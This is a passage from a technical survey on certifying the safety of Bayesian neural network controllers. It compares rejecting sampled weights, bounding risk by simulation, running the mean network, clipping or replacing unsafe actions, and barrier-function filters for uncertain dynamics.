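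This method does not make exploration safe. The guarantee covers only the old task, so the agent can still fall into the new holes while it learns. The guarantee also assumes that the agent always takes its most probable action, but PPO samples actions during training, so the agent could take an unsafe action even on the old task.

If the reward changes but the dangers stay the same, the agent could combine the two approaches by drawing a network from the certified box and always taking that network's most probable action. Its behaviour would vary from draw to draw, but every action would be safe. This would be the safe exploration Lechner and colleagues propose, with a single box for the whole of training.

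### Repairing a certificate after an update

A fixed box requires no new certificates, but the learner can never leave it. Another option is to adjust the old certificate after each update instead of searching for a new one. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) describes a way to do this for ordinary neural controllers in a closed loop. The method first keeps the controller fixed and changes only the last layer of a neural barrier certificate. This step is relatively easy because the conditions on the last-layer weights are linear. If no choice of weights satisfies them, the method also changes the controller, and if that fails too, it retrains both for the affected region.

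In Lechner and colleagues' algorithm, the first stage could come before a full search for a new invariant. But the repair method certifies one controller at a time, and safe exploration needs a certificate that holds for a whole box. The invariant condition is also not linear as it stands, because it applies only to states inside the set, and changing the last layer changes which states are inside.

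The training method in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* could be another way to reduce the computation. Its loss covers all the barrier conditions over whole sets of states, so a loss of exactly zero proves safety. After a small change to the controller, the old certificate may have a loss close to zero, and a little more training might be enough to restore the proof. Nobody appears to have tested this with random weights, where the loss would also have to cover every action that the box allows.

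## Rejecting weights compared with other ways to make the controller safe

Rejection removes unsafe networks before they act. A designer could instead keep all the networks and bound the risk, run only the mean network, or correct dangerous actions as a network outputs them. Correcting actions needs the same kind of certificate as rejection, but it makes every network sampled from the posterior usable.

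### Keeping the whole posterior and bounding the risk

Simulation can estimate the risk of controllers that are far too large for current proofs. Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, did this for a network that steers a car from camera images in the CARLA driving simulator. Only the network's last layers have random weights. A run counts as safe if the car stays within set boundaries at every step up to a fixed time. To estimate the probability of a safe run to within θ, with confidence 1 − γ, the method needs

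n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

independent runs. An error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 runs, however large the network is.

The researchers trained three approximations of the posterior on data from clear weather and compared them at a roundabout. Across different weather conditions, the car stayed safe in 91% of runs with variational inference and 77% with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples the posterior without assuming a Gaussian shape. With Monte Carlo dropout, which switches neurons off at random, the car stayed safe in 87% of runs without rain but only 58% when the tests included rain.

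These controllers combine the predictions of multiple random draws of the weights instead of acting on a single draw. They take the most probable steering angle, so the same image always leads to the same action. The share of draws that roughly agree with this angle measures the controller's confidence. In a second test, the car never avoided an obstacle under unfamiliar conditions. When the researchers made it slow down at low confidence, and brake and call the operator at very low confidence, 90% of runs were safe. Under familiar conditions, the car stayed safe and never stopped.

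A certified bound is stricter than an estimate from simulation. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021) computed such bounds in *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* for a different problem, where the BNN models the dynamics and the controller is an ordinary network. They computed a lower bound on the probability that the system reaches a goal region within N steps without first entering an unsafe state.

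The method divides the state space into cells, gives the goal cells the value 1 and works backwards in time. For each cell, it looks for boxes of weights under which the model takes every state in the cell to cells with a value of at least v. The cell's new value is v times the posterior probability of these boxes, times the probability that the noise stays within an assumed range. If that posterior probability is small, the bound is lower, but the software does not have to reject sampled weights.

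The table compares the certified bounds with the results of 100 simulated runs per system, for starting states near the goal. The last two columns show the results after the researchers trained the controller to raise its certified bound.

| System | Safe in simulation | Certified | Safe in simulation, retrained | Certified, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puck | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Car among obstacles | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
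| Hovercraft | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The bounds can be very loose. For a puck that starts behind an obstacle, the certified probability was 0, although simulated runs from there reached the goal. The bounds also weaken as the number of steps to the goal grows. The experiments assume that the noise stays within a range, which it does with probability 0.99 for each state variable at each step. By the published formula, the bound for a state with four variables that is 30 steps from the goal therefore cannot exceed 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 0.30. A wider range slows this decay but makes each step harder to certify.

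Both approaches cover a finite horizon and depend on a model. Michelmore and colleagues' estimate holds for the simulator, and the certified bound holds for the trained BNN. Either result may not hold for the real system if it behaves differently from the model.

### The fleet argument

Lechner and colleagues object that a 99.9% guarantee is not enough for autonomous vehicles if millions of them are on the road. Among a million vehicles, a 0.1% risk means 1,000 failures on average over the period the guarantee covers.

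That period matters a great deal. In *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021) point out that a failure probability of 0.001 per ten seconds means a safety violation about every three hours. They put the failure probability of human drivers below 10⁻⁷ and demand 10⁻⁸ or less from machines. If a million cars each drive for an hour a day, lowering the rate from 0.001 to 10⁻⁸ reduces daily violations from 360,000 to about four. Zeng and colleagues cite the 10⁻⁸ figure as a reason to aim for absolute safety.

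Testing alone can hardly establish such small probabilities. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁸ takes about 300 million ten-second runs without a failure, or 95 years of continuous driving. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) sets a target of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour and estimates that verifying it would take roughly thirty billion miles of driving data. It also argues that validating a realistic simulator would be harder than building a safe car.

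However, sure safety is only as certain as its premises. If engineers are 99.9% confident that their model of the dynamics is accurate enough, a proof based on that model cannot justify more than 99.9% confidence that the vehicle is safe. For a fleet, the remaining risk may even be worse than the risk of unlucky draws, which affect vehicles one at a time, because a wrong model can affect every vehicle that uses it.

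Cheng and colleagues' experiments show how hard it is to get such premises right. They fitted several kinds of uncertainty model to drone recordings of German motorway traffic and gave the models each driver's intended lane. Even with this information, Gaussian models were reliable only for failure probabilities of about 0.01 and above. A Gaussian tube of five standard deviations around a car's predicted path reached into the neighbouring lanes. This counts against probabilistic guarantees, because their tail probabilities may be wrong by orders of magnitude. It also limits sure safety, because a proof needs an absolute bound on what other drivers might do. A bound that allows for every rare swerve may leave the car no room to drive.

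The software generates a BNN controller's randomness, so the designer knows its distribution exactly. For 65 independent weights, a box of radius 7.7σ contains all but about 10⁻¹² of the posterior. If the designer could certify such a box, the risk from draws outside it would be negligible compared with the risk of a wrong model, even without rejection. But rejecting those draws would then take almost no extra computation. The fleet argument is therefore a good reason to remove a risk that the designer can remove completely, but not to treat the resulting vehicle as perfectly safe.

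### Running only the mean network

The simplest way to remove the risk from random weights is to fix each weight at its posterior mean instead of drawing it at run time. The resulting mean network lies in every box around the posterior means, so any invariant that certifies such a box also certifies the mean network. The mean network is easier to certify than a box, because an invariant that certifies it may not certify the rest of the box. A designer can also use any verification method for ordinary networks.

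Randomness does not help a controller when the state is known and the dynamics are fixed, as the proofs assume. A random controller's probability of achieving its task is an average over the actions it might take, so at least one action does at least as well as the average. Taking the best action in every state therefore gives a deterministic controller that performs at least as well. *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2023) considers only deterministic controllers for this reason.

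This does not show that the mean network is the best deterministic controller. Variational training optimises the average over many draws, so the mean network may perform worse than some networks with nearby weights. Averaging can also combine two good decisions into a bad one. In an example from Michelmore and colleagues, a car can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but the average steering angle would take the car into it. The mean network does not simply average actions, but a designer should still test it separately.

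The remaining randomness has a few possible uses:

- Exploration during training needs varied actions, and Lechner and colleagues extend their method to this setting.
- A controller without memory may need randomness if it cannot observe the full state. For example, a robot that cannot tell two corridors apart may take the same wrong turn forever under a fixed rule.
- An opponent can exploit a controller whose actions are predictable.

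The published proofs assume an accurately measured state and no opponent, so they do not cover the last two cases. Zeng and colleagues' argument from redundancy does not require random actions, because the design they cite, by Lee and colleagues, picks the least uncertain action.

A warning signal does not require random actions either, since a separate monitor can compute it while the mean network chooses the actions. Michelmore and colleagues' car divides these tasks in a similar way.

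A box certificate is useful even if the designer deploys only the mean network, because it covers small errors in the weights. For the linear system with all weights random, the box extends 0.025 on either side of each mean. The proof would therefore still hold if the designer rounded every weight to the nearest multiple of 0.05 to run the network on cheaper hardware.

### Clipping actions into the safe control set

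Zeng and colleagues use their safe control set to select weights, but a controller could also apply it directly to actions. Their set contains every action within γ of a polynomial P(x). Draw any weight vector w from the full posterior, compute the network's action π_w(x), and apply

u = min(max(π_w(x), P(x) − γ), P(x) + γ)

An action inside the interval stays the same, and any other action moves to the nearest end.

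The paper does not describe the clipped controller, but its safety follows from the definition. For fixed weights, π_w and P are continuous, so the clipped controller is continuous. It stays within the safe control set, and any continuous controller that does so is safe. If the weights change during a run, but only finitely often in any bounded time, the controller is still safe because the shared barrier certificate B increases wherever it is zero, under every action in the interval. Either way, the guarantee ends if the state leaves the domain Ψ.

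With clipping, the designer does not need to search for safe boxes of weights. For the mass on a line, with P = −(p + v) and γ = 0.4, suppose a draw of the weights gives u = −0.2 in the state p = 0, v = 1, where B is zero. Without clipping, B would fall at a rate of 0.6 and the state would cross to the unsafe side. Clipping changes the action to −0.6, so B rises at a rate of 0.2.

Clipping often changes actions that are harmless. In the state p = 0, v = 0.5, the interval runs from −0.9 to −0.1, so clipping also changes a gentle push of 0.3, although the state is far from the barrier. A control barrier function filter intervenes less. It picks the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

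rate of change of B ≥ −αB

for a fixed α > 0. B may then fall, but no faster than exponentially, so it never drops below zero if it starts at or above zero. With α = 1, the filter allows every action up to 0.5 in this state and leaves the push of 0.3 alone. At p = 0, v = 1, it requires u ≤ −0.5 and changes the proposed −0.2 to −0.5. It also permits braking much harder than P, which clipping does not.

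### Replacing actions that would leave the invariant

In discrete time, a similar controller follows from the definition of an invariant. Suppose Inv is a safe positive invariant for the mean network. At each step, the controller

1. measures the state x and draws w from the full posterior;
2. uses the model to predict the next state, f(x, π_w(x));
3. applies the drawn network's action if the predicted state is in Inv, and the mean network's action if it is not.

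In both cases the next state is in Inv, so by induction the system is safe forever. Lechner and colleagues do not propose this controller, but it requires less than their method provides, because the invariant only has to work for the mean network. A designer could therefore stop at ε = 0, the first test in their example schedule. It would then no longer matter that the certified box has tiny mass for the linear system with all weights random.

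The hand-made controller with a random output bias shows how replacing unsafe actions differs from rejecting weights. The disc p² + v² ≤ 0.72 is an invariant for its mean network. At p = v = 0.6, the next state stays in the disc only if the action is at most −0.66. The mean action is −0.9 and the bias has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the controller replaces about 31% of the proposed actions there. Near the origin it replaces none, because even the largest action leaves the state well inside the disc. Rejecting weights to keep the same disc invariant would restrict the bias to between −0.24 and 0.24 in every state, which rules out at least 63% of all draws.

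Many of the replacements are unnecessary. For example, an action of zero in the corner takes the state out of the disc, but the mean network could still recover from there, with the position peaking at about 0.88. A larger invariant would allow more of these actions.

Replacement also makes the controller take the mean network's action more often than it would under the posterior. To avoid this, the controller could redraw weights until the action keeps the state in Inv, which takes 1.5 draws on average in the corner. This amounts to rejection with a different safe weight set for each state. The controller still needs the mean network as a fallback in case it finds no suitable draw in time.

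### The price of correcting actions

Clipping requires evaluating a polynomial before every action, which takes little computation. Replacement requires making a prediction with the model and checking the invariant before the next action is due. A fault in the software for either method can remove the protection at any moment. If a controller instead draws its weights once per run from a certified set, all the safety checks are finished before the run begins, which is the strongest practical argument for rejecting weights. The controller also remains an ordinary network, with no filter to change its behaviour abruptly.

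Correcting actions also requires a measurement of the state. The networks in both papers already take the state as input, so their experiments need no extra measurement. But a car that steers from camera images would need a separate estimate of its position and speed. Rejecting weights would also be difficult for such a car, because the proof would need a model of the images.

A designer can allow for small measurement errors by clipping to a narrower range. For the mass on a line, an error of up to 0.05 in each coordinate changes P by at most 0.1. If the software clips the action to within 0.3 of P at the measured state, the action is within 0.4 of P at the true state, as the proof requires.

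Published safety filters show similar trade-offs. *BC-MPPI* (Ezeji, Ziegltrum and colleagues, 2025) deals with controllers that simulate many random action sequences, weight them by cost and apply the average. It describes an earlier filter, Shield-MPPI, which passes each command through a control barrier function. Shield-MPPI kept a racing car on the track throughout its tests, but Ezeji, Ziegltrum and colleagues warn that such filters can lead to worse solutions.

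Their own method uses a BNN to predict whether a sequence will violate a constraint, then reduces the weight of risky sequences instead of removing them. In simulated quadrotor flights with the most complex obstacles, it caused fewer collisions than the standard method but ran at a lower control frequency. It does not guarantee safety, because the BNN explained only 8% of the variance in constraint violations on test data, and the average of two safe sequences can be unsafe if they pass an obstacle on different sides.

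*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) discusses shields, which override unsafe actions at run time. Deterministic shields need a deterministic model and often make the controller too cautious because they guard against the worst case. Probabilistic shields avoid both problems but give a weaker guarantee, which users may find hard to interpret.

### Barriers for uncertain dynamics

Like rejection, both corrections above assume that the dynamics are known exactly. Recent barrier methods relax this assumption. *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions* (Leung and Paré, 2025) treats physical systems whose structure is known but whose energy function must be learned from data. Its posterior describes the system rather than the controller.

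The energy function affects both the barrier and the dynamics, so the method allows for errors in each. It replaces the barrier with a cautious lower bound and subtracts λ standard deviations from the barrier's predicted rate of change. Among the actions that satisfy the barrier condition, it then picks the one closest to the proposed action. A formula gives this action directly if there is only one constraint, but the method has to solve a small optimisation problem if there are several.

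If the two error allowances fail with posterior probabilities of at most η₁ and η₂, the system stays safe for all time with probability at least 1 − (η₁ + η₂). For η₁ = η₂ = 0.05, this probability is at least 90%. The bound does not decay with time because the uncertainty concerns one fixed system. If the learned model is close enough to that system at the start, it remains so, whereas drawing new Gaussian weights at every step adds new risk each time.

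The guarantee requires well-calibrated error allowances and a filter that can always find a suitable action. In simulations of a mass on a spring, using a model trained on 25 noisy observations, the filter kept the system safe even when the controller was designed to violate the constraints. In repeated trials, there were fewer violations with more training data. But the observed violation rate differed more from the predicted limit when the limit was strict, which is when a safety-critical system would need the most accuracy.

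Other methods handle cases where the system's model changes or is missing. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety filter for aerial vehicles disturbed by wind or a payload. The filter learns the disturbance during flight and becomes more cautious when its estimate is uncertain. Its safety guarantee comes with a probability bound and assumes that the dynamics and the trajectory are sufficiently smooth. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) derives a deterministic guarantee from observed single steps of the system, without needing its equations, but assumes that the dynamics are Lipschitz continuous.

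A BNN controller could supply the proposed actions for these filters. The filter's guarantee would then cover every posterior draw, as long as the filtered controller meets the method's continuity conditions. The remaining probability of failure would come from uncertainty about the system.

In the table, sure safety always assumes an exact model and accurate measurements.

| Option | Guarantee | Horizon | Run-time cost | Effect on the controller's posterior |
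|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulate runs (Michelmore and colleagues) | Estimated probability of safety, with a known margin of error | Finite | None for the estimate | None |
| Certify a BNN model of the dynamics (Wicker and colleagues) | Lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal safely | Finite | None | None, since the controller is an ordinary network |
| Run only the mean network | Sure safety | Infinite | One network evaluation per action | Removes all randomness |
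| Reject weights | Sure safety | Infinite | One or more draws and checks whenever the weights change | Truncates it to the certified set |
| Clip actions | Sure safety | Infinite, while the state stays in Ψ | One polynomial evaluation per action | Keeps all draws but changes actions outside the interval |
| Replace actions | Sure safety | Infinite | One prediction and one invariant check per action | Keeps all draws but replaces some actions |
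| Filter with a learned model (Leung and Paré) | Safety with a chosen posterior probability | Infinite | A formula or small optimisation per action | Keeps all draws but changes some actions |
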